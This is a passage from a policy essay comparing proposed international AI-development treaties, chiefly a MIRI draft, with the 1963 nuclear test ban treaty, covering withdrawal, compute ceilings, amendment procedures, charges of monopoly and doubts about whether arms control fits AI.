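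The exit clause would work formally, but it would let a member escape very quickly. The members would already own large data centres, which they could lawfully use to run existing models. A state with 100,000 H100s could give notice, wait three months, and pass the ceiling just over three weeks later with its chips running at half speed. Finke recommends four months' notice for a different danger, that a state outside the agreement suddenly gets enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members would have time to respond.

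The MIRI draft lets a state withdraw over "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's "subject matter", the wording Harriman and Gromyko settled on in 1963, though it cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as the precedent. But it changes the other terms of withdrawal. A state must give a year's notice, and before it leaves it must hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, the draft still allows other members to attack it if it tries to build superintelligence. The Senate, for whose sake Harriman insisted on a right to withdraw, seems unlikely to be satisfied with this version.

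Unlike the 1963 treaty, an AI agreement also needs a way to end once it has succeeded. Nobody loses much if states never test in the air again, but a permanent limit on AI would mean giving up its benefits for good. Finke looked at eight treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and START, and found that none set out conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. He suggests a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue.

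The scope clause is the first whose failure would defeat the treaty and could not be repaired by a side agreement. An explosion in the air is the same in 2026 as in 1963, but a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP permits more capable models every year. The drafters would have to keep lowering it, and under the 1963 rules they could hardly do so in time. Six governments proposed an amendment in August 1988, and the conference did not meet until January 1991. If training methods had become three times as efficient each year over those 29 months, the largest lawful run at the end would have matched a run with about fourteen times as much compute at the start. Even then, either drafter could have vetoed the change.

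Scher and colleagues try to avoid this by letting the head of a technical body change the limits immediately. A change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. These rules are much more flexible than those of 1963, but they remove the vote that ordinary members had.

### The charge of monopoly

In 1963 China complained that the nuclear powers were protecting a monopoly, and that complaint would fit the MIRI draft rather well. The draft would let people go on using existing models, including some American companies' models that were trained with at least 20 times more computing than anyone could lawfully use for a new one, so a newcomer could never train an equivalent.

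Ordinary members would also have less say than they had under the 1963 treaty. The United States and China would form an executive council that could amend the agreement alone. Ardenia could recommend an amendment, but the council would not have to adopt it, and no number of other members could pass one or force a conference. Under these rules, the campaign that led to the 1991 conference could have used only the review meeting that the draft provides every three years.

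One reply from defenders of a two-power agreement is that the founders would be stopping too. In 1963 the Americans and Soviets kept improving their warheads underground, whereas the MIRI draft would halt the development of more capable general models everywhere. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead. If the research ban worked, this would be a better answer to the charge than any the drafters had in 1963.

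Scher and colleagues also argue that the present race leads to a far worse monopoly, because whoever first built a superintelligence and kept control of it might hold unrivalled power. They think one to ten people could end up with that power. The Persuasion essay concludes from this that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building such a system. A government that thinks superintelligence is decades away, or impossible, would see only the inequality.

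Another reply is that the founders could share power later. The MIRI draft allows the council to add members, but only if both founders agree. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers a fairer model because it gives the leading states extra weight without letting two of them decide everything. According to Wasil and colleagues, its board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology, and all the agency's members elect the other 22 for two-year terms.

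The drafters could also promise other states access to their AI systems. China would not rely on a similar promise of Soviet missile protection in 1963, and other governments could be similarly wary of depending on American or Chinese AI.

Dodge and Hochberg make nearly the opposite charge. They believe China wants an agreement because it is behind, and would sign, ignore the rules and catch up while American companies obeyed them. This suspicion and the Chinese suspicion of an American monopoly can each prevent an agreement, though they cannot both be right about who would gain.

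### Whether to write a treaty at all

Dodge and Hochberg argue that arms control is the wrong tool for AI because AI is not a class of weapon. The same model can write a legal brief, a fraudulent email and a plan for a new protein, with "no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of their article that contains this argument. The argument is a strong objection to rules about how people use AI, because satellites and inspectors could not enforce them in every office. It is weaker against limits on training, since chips are physical objects and large numbers of them need buildings and power. Dodge and Hochberg also want Washington to deny China advanced chips, a policy that also depends on tracking them.

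Others see politics as a bigger obstacle than technology. Ferguson sees little sign of an arms control agreement on AI between the United States and China. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the old approach of managing nuclear risks by treaty is unlikely to work now that there are three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes. Its researchers see more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons.

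Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes a narrow conversation between Washington and Beijing about the most extreme risks, beginning with how to test models for them. The proposal has some basis, since Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's.

This would be closer to the 1958 Conference of Experts than to the 1963 Moscow talks. The experts gave the diplomats something to negotiate about, but within months the Americans stopped trusting the experts' estimates of how well underground tests could be detected. Methods for testing AI models are also new, and the models change much faster than bombs did.
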